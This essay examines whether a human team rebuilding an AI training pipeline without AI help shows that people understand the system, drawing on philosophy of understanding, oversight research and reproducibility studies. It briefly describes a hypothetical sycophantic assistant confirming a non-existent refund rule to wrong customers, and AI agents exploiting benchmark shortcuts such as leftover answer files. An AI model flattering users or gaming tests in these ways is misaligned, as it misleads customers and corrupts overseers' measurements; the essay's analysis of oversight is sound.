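# Does passing a rebuild test show that people understand an AI system?

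## What a rebuild test is and what it is supposed to show

A rebuild test, also called reconstitution, is an exercise in which a human team reconstructs an AI system, or part of one, without help from AI. Judges then decide whether the result works. The test responds to a recent worry that people who approve AI-written code may have stopped understanding it. AI models now write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports of its model, Claude. Supporters of the test reason that if a team can still put the system together by hand, people still understand what AI has helped to build.

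How good that reasoning is depends on what the team rebuilds, on what it has to work from, and on what "understand" means.

### How a large model is made and run

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, billions of numbers, determine what it predicts from the text it receives. The stack is the software, data and machinery that a developer uses to train the model and run it for users.

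Engineers start work on the stack by preparing the data. They gather text and code, filter out duplicates and junk, and decide on the mix, such as how much should be code. Next comes pretraining, which starts with random weights. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of chips, and much of the engineering goes into keeping those chips busy and recovering when some fail. The resulting model can continue almost any text but doesn't consistently respond to questions with answers.

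That habit comes from post-training, the later stages of training, which shape a model's behavior through examples and rewards. Developers usually train the model first on sample conversations. The model then generates many answers of its own, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more common. The score may come from a program that checks whether code runs correctly, or from a reward model, a second model trained to imitate human preferences between answers.

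During evaluation, developers test the model's ability and safety, and they may return to an earlier stage if the results are poor. In the last stage, serving, software loads the weights onto machines, schedules requests from many users at once, and often adds standing instructions and filters.

People write an AI system's training code and choose its data, with more and more help from AI, but training sets the weights. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell describe such a system's behaviour as "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from that code and the weights (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). An engineer can therefore read every line of the training code and still not know how the resulting model will act.

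### The four settings of a test

Suppose a company has a small post-training pipeline that turns a pretrained model with a billion weights into an assistant that answers customers' questions. The company asks five engineers to rebuild the pipeline without using AI. Before anyone can interpret the result, the organisers have to decide who takes part, what the team receives, what help to bar, and what counts as success.

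The choice of people determines whose understanding is tested. If the five built the original, they will be able to rebuild part of it from memory. If they are newcomers, a pass depends more on general skill and on the quality of the company's documents. If the company picks its five best engineers, an outsider learns little from their success about the staff who approve day-to-day changes to the pipeline.

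The supplied materials are whatever the team receives at the start, such as code, data, documents, configuration files or trained weights. A generous organiser might provide the pretrained model, the reward model, the training data and a file listing every numerical setting, while a stricter one might provide only the pretrained model and a two-page description. These choices can greatly affect how hard the rebuild is. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the central claims of machine-learning papers, using four agents and 400 pairings of agent and paper. The best success rate was 41% when the original code, data and weights were available, and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper. The size of the drop may well differ for people, but they would probably also find the second task harder.

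A rule against AI help is hard to write. It would exclude chat assistants and coding agents, but the team will also want to use web search, which may show AI summaries above the results, and open-source libraries, which may contain AI-written code. One such library can reduce the core of a post-training pipeline to a few dozen lines, so a team allowed to use it mostly shows that it can call the library.

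A rebuild test also needs a standard of success. The loosest requires only that the pipeline run to the end without crashing. A stricter one requires the new model to score within, say, two percentage points of the old one on a fixed set of evaluations. Two runs of the same code with different random starting conditions normally end in different weights, so judges cannot require identical weights, and someone has to choose how much difference to allow.

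MirrorCode, from the research group Epoch AI, is a good example of how to state the terms of a rebuild test exactly. It asks AI agents to recreate command-line programs. The agents can run the original program on any input and see the output, and they get its documentation and some example test inputs. They don't get the source code or web access. The finished program is judged by end-to-end tests. This kind of test suits an ordinary program better than a trained model, because an ordinary program usually has a definite right output for each input.

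(A similar name is in use for something else. The "reconstruction test" in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) asks whether a reader who has only the record of a decision can predict if the choice would change when the task does. Nobody builds anything in it.)

### Three kinds of understanding

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that whether someone understands a thing well enough depends on the person, the object and the purpose. On that view, the claim "people understand the system" is incomplete. For AI systems, it helps to separate three things the claim could mean.

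- **Procedural understanding** is knowing which steps produce a working system.
- **Design understanding** is knowing why the steps work, and so what would happen if one were changed.
- **Behavioural understanding** is knowing why the trained model acts as it does, and being able to predict how it will act in new situations.

The five engineers can have the first of these without the other two, and one line of their pipeline is enough to show how. In the reward stage, the training software looks for weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

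average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a customer's question, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward signal for that answer. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the same model before the reward stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

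Suppose the configuration file lists β as 0.05. An engineer with procedural understanding enters 0.05, starts the run and gets a working assistant. An engineer with design understanding also knows why the penalty that β scales is there. The reward model is an imperfect measure of what customers want, and training too freely for a high score tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. Setting β to zero makes this worse, but if β is very high, the model barely learns. The same engineer would also see that the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a colleague doubles every reward and leaves β at 0.05, the penalty has half its former weight relative to the reward. The engineer who only copied the number has no reason to expect trouble from that change.

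An engineer can understand how a system was built without understanding how it behaves. If the people whose preferences went into the reward model slightly favoured answers that agreed with them, the finished assistant might give in to customers who are wrong, for example by confirming a refund rule that does not exist. This would be misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims or habits that its developers did not intend. The code contains nothing about agreement, so an engineer could explain β perfectly and have no idea that the habit was there. A faithful rebuild from the same data would probably reproduce the habit, and the rebuilt pipeline would still pass if the evaluations did not check for it.

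Conversely, a tester who has spent months talking to the assistant may predict its lapses very well without being able to build it.

There are also real cases of people building something without understanding its design. Willison (2026) relays an account by Margaret-Anne Storey, a software-engineering researcher, of a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make even simple changes to the project they had built without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey dug further, she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one coach's recollection of one team, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

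### Why oversight is thought to need understanding

Interest in testing whether people understand an AI system comes from the view that they need this understanding to oversee it, which means monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) states that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to take it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that this understanding may not last. It draws on decades of automation research to argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight requires.

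Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least a person in a given role must still understand about a task for their oversight to be meaningful. They call anything below it "empty oversight", where someone still clicks the approval button but can no longer judge what they are approving.

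They divide the requirement into three capacities. Verification is the ability to find faults in an output that looks plausible. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind the output, including its assumptions and trade-offs, without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that a task should stop or go to someone else. In their view, strength in one capacity cannot make up for the loss of another.

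*Position* argues that oversight collapses at a threshold rather than declining gradually, because a working AI system hides the staff's loss of understanding. Nobody notices the loss while tests pass and the dashboards look normal. Then something unusual happens, and people have to work out quickly which assumption failed. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The mechanism is plausible, but *Position* does not measure where the threshold lies or show that there is one.

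Lin and colleagues recommend regular drills without AI, which is close to the idea of a rebuild test, but they do not ask for full manual skill. A software developer needs to understand how the system can fail, what its architecture is for, and which conditions must always hold in it, but need not remember syntax. The unaided checks they suggest for software teams include diagnosing planted bugs and tracing the causes of an incident. Rebuilding a whole system is a different demand. Programmers who are out of practice might fail it despite having more than enough of this understanding, and a team might pass it without showing whether its members would know when to stop.

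### The case for the test

The best argument for a rebuild test is that people are bad at judging how well they understand AI-assisted work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each describing one task and how the researcher had checked the AI's contribution. Over half described running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Their confidence in their checking was associated mainly with confidence in the tool and in themselves, and had no association with the methods they reported. A survey asking staff whether they understand their stack would have the same problem, so a rebuild test has them attempt a rebuild instead of rating themselves.

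A rebuild test can also reveal missing knowledge. Suppose the original team had removed a batch of misleading examples from the training data by hand and never wrote it down. Everyone would believe the documents were complete until the five engineers followed them and got a worse assistant. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* argues more generally that a repository containing an answer is a resource, and that a group understands collectively only if its people can connect that resource to what they can do. A rebuild tests whether they can make that connection.

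Taking the AI away matters because success with AI can hide a lack of learning. *Agentivism* (2026) proposes a theory in which a person who completes a task with AI has learned from it only if they can then do something more, such as explain why the answer fits, say when it would fail, or reproduce the reasoning with less help. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) supports this concern with a randomised trial of 52 developers who were learning a new programming library. AI assistance lowered their scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it to get explanations and did not delegate the work.

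Finally, it is hard to pass a rebuild test just by sounding knowledgeable. An engineer might explain the drift penalty convincingly but then write it with the wrong sign. The software would then reward drifting, and the evaluations would probably show it.

### Whether anyone has run one

Searches up to December 2026 found no AI developer that has run a rebuild test on its own stack or published the results of one, though a company could have done so privately. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose oral examinations of research staff, knew of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that requires evidence of staff understanding for development to continue. They also found that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about the automation of their research measures what staff understand. The closest is the rate at which people step in to correct an AI agent, but an engineer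 may step in just because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code.

Anthropic's trial with the 52 developers is the closest any AI company has come to running a rebuild test, but it only loosely resembles one. It tested people on a library that was new to them and did not require anyone to reconstruct a system. Evidence about what passing a rebuild test would prove therefore has to come from other sources.

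Passing a rebuild test may not show that people understand the system, for three reasons. First, a team can copy what it does not understand, which would produce a false pass, meaning a pass without the understanding the test is meant to show. Second, the test may cover parts of the stack that AI never changes, while people lose track of the parts that it does change. Third, people who can build a model may still be unable to notice that it is misaligned.

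## Theories of understanding: does being able to build something count?

The objection that a team can copy what it does not understand depends on building and understanding being separate, which some philosophers would dispute. On one old view, people who have made a thing know it better than anyone else could, so passing a rebuild test would be strong evidence of understanding. More recent accounts tie understanding to other abilities, such as explaining why a thing works or predicting what a change would do, which a team might lack even after a flawless rebuild.

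### Knowing what one has made

In 1710, the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* that "the criterion and rule of the true is to have made it." Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, interprets this as the doctrine that the true and the made are interchangeable. Vico argued that knowing a thing properly means knowing its causes, and that a maker brings those causes together. On this view, people can know geometry with confidence because they invented its points and lines, but only God fully knows nature, because God made it.

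If Vico is right that the true and the made are interchangeable, making a thing is enough for knowing it, and a pass would prove understanding. The five engineers who rebuild the customer-service assistant write its training code, and Vico's principle fits the parts of the code that they worked out for themselves. It fits the trained model less well, because training sets the weights and the engineers only set up the conditions for it, much as an experimenter does in a laboratory. Esposito explains in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* that Vico thought people who reproduce a natural phenomenon understand it in part, and that they can control and predict nature without ever fully understanding it. By that standard, retraining a model would give the engineers partial knowledge of it.

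Vico later extended the principle to history, arguing that people made their own laws, languages and institutions. The historian Perez Zagorin objected that history is, if anything, harder to know than nature because language is ambiguous. Esposito answers that Vico meant the development of the human mind, not history in the modern professional sense. That may answer the objection to Vico, but Zagorin's point still applies to things that many people make together. Hundreds of people may have contributed to a large company's stack without any of them knowing how it all works.

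The physicist Richard Feynman left a more famous line on his last blackboard at the California Institute of Technology before his death in 1988. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* quotes it as "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute later wrote a slightly altered version into the DNA of a synthetic cell.

The line sounds like support for rebuild tests, but it says nothing about what a pass proves. A condition is necessary for something that cannot happen without it, and sufficient for something that it guarantees. Fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run, but a full tank does not guarantee that the engine will start. Feynman made creation necessary for understanding. With C for "I can create it" and U for "I understand it", his sentence is

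not C → not U, which is equivalent to U → C.

Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." If he was right, a team that cannot build an AI system does not understand it. Passing a rebuild test establishes that a team can build the system. To conclude that the team also understands it, a supporter of the test would need to show that being able to build a system is enough for understanding it, which Feynman did not say.

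The claim that we must be able to create something to understand it also needs some care, since nobody can create a star, yet astrophysicists understand a good deal about stars. Feynman probably meant something narrower by "create". Another line on the same board, *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved* (the title of Colosimo 2012), suggests that he meant working out a result for himself. Engineers who derived a pipeline from a two-page description would have done something similar, unlike engineers who typed in the values from a configuration file.

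### Handling cases that nobody has supplied

In *Understanding Why* (2015), Alison Hills describes what people can do when they understand why something is so. Suppose q is the reason for some fact p. Someone can correctly believe that p because q simply because an expert said so, but Hills does not count this as understanding. The person must also grasp how p and q are related, which Hills breaks down into six abilities. The first four are to follow someone else's explanation of why p, explain it in one's own words, infer p from q, and identify q as the reason when given only p. The last two are to do the same in a similar case, inferring p′ from q′ and identifying q′ as the reason when given only p′.

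For example, let p be the fact that answers got worse when someone set β, the penalty strength in the engineers' pipeline, to zero. The reason, q, is that nothing then kept the model from exploiting the reward model's faults. An engineer could memorise that sentence, but to satisfy Hills he would also have to see that much the same cause explains a case such as p′, that answers got worse when a colleague doubled every reward and left β alone.

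A rebuild test does not directly require any of the six abilities. Nobody on the team has to explain anything, and one working version is enough to pass. A team that runs into trouble will probably use some of the abilities anyway, since tracing a bad result to its source involves inferring q from p. The amount of trouble depends on the supplied materials, and a team with a complete configuration file might have very little.

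People learn many practices without learning the reasons for them. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, distinguish adopting a method because it seems to work from adopting it because someone has given convincing reasons. They cite findings that young children, unlike apes, copy even the irrelevant steps of a demonstration.

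Hills may require too much verbal explanation. A good mechanic may know what an engine will do next but be hopeless at explaining it, and experiments have tried to separate skill from explanation. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, Henk de Regt emphasises skill, calling a theory intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. His test is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences in outline, without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

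De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extend this test from theories to technology. They consider an artefact intelligible to people who can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation "without practically performing its operation". The usual rebuild test, however, lets a team run its pipeline as often as time and money allow. A team can therefore pass by trying ten values of β and keeping the one that scores best, without having foreseen any of the results.

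In another respect their account is kinder to the test, because it defines technological understanding as the ability to achieve an aim by using an artefact. What this demands depends on what is already fixed:

- In operation, both the aim and the artefact are fixed, as when a taxi driver uses a car.
- In design, the aim is fixed, but someone has to think up and construct an artefact that achieves it.
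- In innovation, both are open.

On this scheme, what a rebuild test measures depends partly on the materials supplied. If the company tells the five engineers only that it wants an assistant for customers' questions, they have to design one. If it gives them the old code and every setting, it has already done most of the designing, and their success is closer to competent operation. Passing when given only the aim would therefore be good evidence of design understanding but poor evidence of behavioural understanding, since an assistant can achieve its aim and still have a bad habit nobody asked for. De Jong and De Haro developed the account for physical artefacts and say that software would need further theoretical work, so applying it to a training pipeline is tentative.

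The philosopher James Woodward offers a more exact version of the ability to handle new cases. He holds that an explanation should let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, traces this interventionist account of explanation to work Woodward published from 2003 onwards. An intervention is roughly a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Changing β alone would be an intervention on β, but changing the training data at the same time would not, since nobody could tell which change had made the difference.

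Suppose that, with everything else held fixed, the quality of the finished assistant is Q = f(β). The engineers get a single value, β = 0.05, from the configuration file, and passing the test confirms that f(0.05) is high enough. To answer Woodward's questions, they would also need to know roughly how Q changes at other values of β, including that it is poor at zero and at very high values. An engineer who knows this and one who believes that β hardly matters would both pass.

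Franklin-Hall objects that Woodward puts too few limits on which factors an explanation may mention. She argues that his account therefore either gives no reason to prefer general explanations to detailed ones or implies that we should prefer explanations so general that they are nearly empty. Anyone assessing engineers faces a practical version of this problem, because saying that a team can answer what-if questions means little until someone specifies which factors the questions are about. "What if we doubled β?" is about design, "What if a customer insisted, wrongly, that we had promised a refund?" is about behaviour, and hardly anyone could answer "What if this one weight were larger?"

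### What the documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text is a by-product. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and why each part is as it is. When someone wants a change, she can see how the new demand resembles things the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur believed that nobody could reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, any more than they could write rules for recognising a face, so no document could hold the whole theory.

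His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its main proposals for adding the new features made no use of facilities already built into the compiler, which the documents discussed at length. Group B instead planned patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

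Naur's example is a recollection with no control group, but it does show what a rebuild test could miss. He points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct outward behaviour. Judges who looked only at the output would have accepted group B's patches as readily as group A's solutions.

He also described programs as alive or dead. A program is alive while a team that has its theory remains in charge of it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, code that an AI model wrote and nobody studied would be dead from the start.

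Naur held that it is "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory merely from its documentation. Jimmy Miller quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who accepted the idea of programming as theory building but called this claim unproved and trusted in better methods of documentation. Naur himself thought that programmers would rarely have only the documentation to work from, because new programmers usually know something of the original team's theory.

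Suppose Naur was right, and a team of newcomers nonetheless passes a rebuild test using only documents. They may have copied the text without acquiring any theory, which would be a false pass. Or they may have developed a theory of their own. Naur recommended that a new team discard a dead program's text and solve the problem afresh, because fitting a theory to someone else's text is slow and frustrating. But he also expected the new theory to differ from the old one. The newcomers would then understand the pipeline they had built, but not necessarily the one the company was still running. If the original contained an odd filter that quietly removed a certain type of question, and the newcomers had solved the problem without it, their pass would not mean that anyone knew what the filter was for.

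Still, Naur's view gives the rebuild test some support. He held that building a program is the same as building its theory, so engineers who worked out a pipeline for themselves would have design understanding of it. The judges would have to determine whether the engineers did so, since a copied pipeline may run just as well.

If people acquire the theory by building, a rebuild test can also produce the understanding it is supposed to detect. Five engineers who understood little on the first day might understand a great deal six weeks later. That would be a good reason to use rebuilds as training, but the company still wouldn't know whether the engineers had understood the AI-written changes they approved the month before the test.

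### Whether knowing the training recipe is enough

The programs Naur described do what their text specifies, but a neural network gets most of its abilities from training. Some researchers therefore argue that understanding a network means understanding its training recipe. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the best case for this view in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They argue that people can understand only what they can describe compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, even though it has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Researchers also could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable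 numbers, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

Lillicrap and Kording think the obstacle lies in the world the networks learn about. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil. Children and clowns often hold them, and one is red in a famous song. No short formula yields all these facts, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store many more like them.

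The recipe remains short. It consists of the architecture (how the network's units connect), the learning rule (how training changes the weights) and the objective (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower). People can write these down, teach them and vary them. Lillicrap and Kording say that such recipes let others produce working systems and support useful interventions and predictions. But someone who had only the trained weights and didn't know how the learning worked could do little with the network beyond its original task.

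This is a real argument for a rebuild test. Engineers who can vary the recipe and predict the results have design understanding, and can answer many of Woodward's questions. If nobody can understand a trained network more deeply than that, it also seems unfair to fault a team for not doing so. But just following the recipe would not meet this standard, so a team that passes would also need to show that it can change the recipe intelligently.

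The reply is that knowing the recipe is not enough to predict particular behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording concede that "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Suppose the company trains two assistants with the same architecture, learning rule and objective, but uses preference data from a different group of people for each, and only one group favours agreement. The assistant trained on that group's data gives in to customers who are wrong, and the other corrects them. An engineer who knows only the recipe cannot tell which assistant will give in, because she knows exactly the same things about both.

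Adding the data to the description does not obviously help. Lillicrap and Kording remark that someone who heard the contents and label of every training image read out would still not meaningfully understand the whole. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) goes further. It imagines scientists who know all of an artificial network's connections, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history, and still treats it as an open question what understanding the network would mean for them.

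People who have the recipe sometimes cannot foresee even the general course of training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a researcher accidentally discovered an effect that researchers now call grokking, after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on holiday. The model had seemed only to be memorising its training data, but with the extra training it abruptly became good at examples it had never seen.

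None of this refutes Lillicrap and Kording's advice to neuroscientists, which was to study how brains learn before trying to decode every connection. For someone who wants to build a better network, the recipe probably is the most useful thing to know. But an overseer's job includes noticing that a particular answer is wrong and guessing where else the same fault will appear. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that readable descriptions of trained networks might come later, and researchers have since rebuilt a few small network components by hand from an explanation of how they work.

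The table shows what passing the test would establish under each account of understanding. The procedural column is the same for every account because a team that passes has, by definition, found steps that work.

| Account | Procedural understanding | Design understanding | Behavioural understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vico | Yes | Yes, for the parts the team worked out itself | In part |
| Feynman | Yes | Does not follow | Does not follow |
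| Hills | Yes | Only if the team can also explain the design and handle similar cases | No |
| de Regt; de Jong and De Haro | Yes | Only if the team can foresee effects without running the system | No |
| Woodward | Yes | Only if the team can say what other settings would do | No |
| Naur | Yes | Yes, for the team's own version, if it did not copy | No |
| Lillicrap and Kording | Yes | Yes, if the team can vary the recipe and predict the result | No |

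## How much a pass proves when a team can copy

Vico and Naur would credit a team with understanding only the parts of a system that it worked out for itself. Judges who see only a working pipeline cannot tell which parts those were. A team can copy even a whole complex machine, as Soviet engineers did with an American bomber in the 1940s. A pass is therefore evidence of understanding but not proof, and its strength depends largely on what the organisers give the team at the start.

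### A pass as evidence

A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a driving examiner passed nearly everyone, including people who could not drive, a licence would be little evidence that its holder could drive. How strongly passing a rebuild test supports the claim that a team understands the system depends on how much more likely the team is to pass if it does than if it does not.

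Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Start with the odds, before the test, that the team understands. Multiply them by the pass rate of teams that understand, divided by the pass rate of teams that don't. The result is the odds after a pass. In symbols, with U for "the team has design understanding":

P(U | pass) / P(not U | pass) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(pass | U) / P(pass | not U)]

Here P(pass | U) is the probability that a team passes if it has design understanding. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a pass should not change anyone's mind.

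The pass rates in this example are invented. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its five engineers have design understanding of their pipeline, and it gives them the full code repository for the rebuild test. With the repository, 90% of teams that have design understanding would pass, but so would 80% of teams that don't, because they can mostly run the code they were given. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to about 53%.

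Now suppose the company supplies only a written specification. Teams that understand the system pass 60% of the time, and teams that don't understand it pass 10% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 6, and a pass raises the probability that a team understands the system to about 86%.

If 200 teams took the test and half of them understood the system, 170 would pass with the repository, including 90 that understood. With only the specification, 70 would pass, including 60 that understood the system. A company that mainly wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to give teams the repository, even though a pass is then weaker evidence of understanding.

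How confident someone should be after a pass also depends on how confident they were before it. A sceptic who began 20% confident that the team understood the system would move only to 22% after a pass with the repository, but to 60% after a pass with the specification.

The 60% rate is at least plausible for skilled people. *RECLAIM* cites a long replication effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers, or 64%, without using the original code. The 10% rate is much less certain, because there are no published rebuild tests to show how often teams without understanding would pass. The conclusion is sensitive to that rate. If it were 30% instead of 10%, a pass with the specification would raise the probability to only 67%.

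The ratio also depends on the kind of understanding in question. A rebuild does not require predicting the assistant's behaviour, so teams with and without behavioural understanding might well pass at the same rate. In that case, passing even the harder test would be no evidence of behavioural understanding.

### What a failure proves

In the same example, a team that fails with the repository has about a 33% chance of understanding the pipeline, since 10% of teams that understand it fail and 20% of those that don't. With the specification, the failure rates are 40% and 90%, which gives about 31%. A failure is therefore about equally strong evidence against understanding in either test, although it is much rarer in the easier test, with the repository. In that test, a failure lowers the estimate by 17 percentage points, while a pass raises it by only three.

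But a team can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five of the paper's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They worked without AI in 25 sessions and with an AI agent in another 25. In the sessions without AI, they could search the web but had to ignore AI summaries. A rebuild test would need a rule like this.

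Five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with AI did. Much of the trouble seems to have come from getting other people's code to run. Participants said the agent helped set up the software in every session where they had it, and on four papers it fully repaired missing or broken files that people working alone could not. Failing because of a broken file does not show that someone didn't understand the paper.

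Such failures make failing the test weaker evidence, but they don't weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose a fifth of all teams run out of time regardless of what they understand. With the specification, the pass rates fall from 60% and 10% to 48% and 8%. The ratio is still 6, so a pass is as strong evidence as before, but a team that fails now has a 36% chance of understanding. With the repository, that chance rises from 33% to 44%, close to the 50% the company started with.

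The specification may also be at fault. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) cites researchers who tried to reproduce the results of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They were held up because the first paper left out several details, so their difficulty was mainly evidence about the paper.

### What each supplied item lets a team skip

Gundersen sorts reproductions by what the original investigators share: a written description alone, or one accompanied by code, data, or both. Sharing more makes the result easier to reproduce, but success then shows less about whether the conclusion holds in general. In the extreme case, other people run the same program on the same hardware, which Gundersen says means only that "someone else pushes a button".

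He was writing about confidence in scientific results, but a similar trade-off applies to confidence in a team. However, some materials save the team from work that has little to do with understanding, and supplying those could improve the test.

The clearest case is a container, a packaged software environment with the right version of every library already installed, so the team can skip the installation. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' examples, a program crashed because the path to its working folder was too long. An engineer who understood reward signals perfectly could still spend an afternoon fixing that crash. But differences in software can also change results, and a team that receives a container may never find out which differences matter.

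Run instructions list the commands to enter and their order, so a team can skip working out what each script is for and which ones depend on others. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce results from published code, gives an idea of how much such help matters. One agent scored 44% when the results were already in the files, 33% when it received a command that ran the code in a container, and 16% when it had to install the software and find the right command itself. The hardest level removed both the container and the instructions, so the scores don't show which mattered more. Such gaps also close as agents improve. Nadgir and colleagues found that one agent scored 100% on a corrected version of the hardest level.

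The configuration file probably weakens a test of design understanding more than either of these does. Somebody chose each number in it by argument or by trial and error, and an engineer who copies the value of β, the strength of the drift penalty, skips the reasoning behind it.

Supplying the data lets the rebuilding team skip deciding what to collect, what to throw out and how to mix the rest. If the original team had removed misleading examples by hand, engineers given the cleaned data would never find out, while engineers given the raw data would have to discover the problem themselves.

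Trained weights let a team skip training, or part of it. In *RECLAIM*, the best success rate was 27% when agents had the code and data but had to train the model, and 41% when they also had the weights. The two groups contained different papers, so the weights may not explain the whole gap. The reward model's weights would especially help the five engineers, who could then skip collecting people's preferences between answers and would not need to ask whose preferences the model was trained on.

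The code is the most obvious thing to copy, and a team can infer a surprising amount from it even when part is missing. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, took the code behind four machine-learning papers and deleted functions, short blocks of code averaging 26 lines. AI agents had to write the missing code and reproduce the results. With one function missing, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 35.3% of the time when it could read the paper and 34.1% when it could not, because it could often work out the missing function from the remaining code. If someone started from even odds that the agent had access to the paper, learning only that it had passed would raise the probability to just 51%.

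Access to the paper helped the agent more as Kim and colleagues deleted more code. With four functions missing, the agent failed completely without the paper. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and having an explanation is not the same as understanding it. Still, the experiment shows how a test taker can fill a gap by matching the surrounding code.

Organisers cannot stop copying just by telling a team to think for itself, because copying is more likely to work. Nadgir and colleagues examined how agents dealt with code that would not run and found that repairing the original worked 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting it from scratch. People under a deadline would have the same incentive to keep the old code and change as little as possible.

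A team can also copy from files that nobody meant to supply. Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks in the hardest level of *CORE-Bench*, such as answers that an agent could read in files left over from an earlier run. These shortcuts were hard to spot until agents became good enough to exploit them. A company's repository might contain old logs or a colleague's notes on what had worked, and the organisers might not know they were there.

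### Rebuild checks in ordinary software

Software developers already have an exact form of rebuild test, and passing it requires no understanding of the program. Compilers turn a program's source code into a file called a binary. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate "bit-by-bit identical copies" of the result. The program's authors or distributors specify which details of the environment matter, so the person doing the rebuild has nothing to decide.

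OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that reproducible builds let outsiders verify the path from source to binary and counter attacks on the build process. If several parties build the same program and one gets a different file, that file is suspect. But a match shows only that the binary came from the source. If the source contains a mistake, everyone who rebuilds the program will reproduce the mistake, and they can do so without reading the code.

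A faithful rebuild can even carry forward a flaw that is not in the source. Developers often use an existing version of a compiler to build the next one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a flaw hidden in a compiler's binary could survive every rebuild from clean source code. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson's condition gives little support to rebuild tests, because hardly any team could meet it. The five engineers will use somebody else's compiler, libraries and chips, and probably a pretrained model. Thompson used the compiler only as an example, and noted that the same problem could arise in other programs that handle programs, or in the hardware.

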